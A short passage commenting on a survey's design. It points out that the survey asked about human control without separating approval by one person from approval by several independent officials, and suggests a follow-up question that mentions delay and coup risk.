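The survey's questions covered human control but not whether several people should have to approve, so a respondent who wants one general to decide would give the same answers as one who wants five independent officials to decide. To find out whether voters would support requiring several approvals, researchers would have to offer them that choice and mention both the delay and the risk of a coup.
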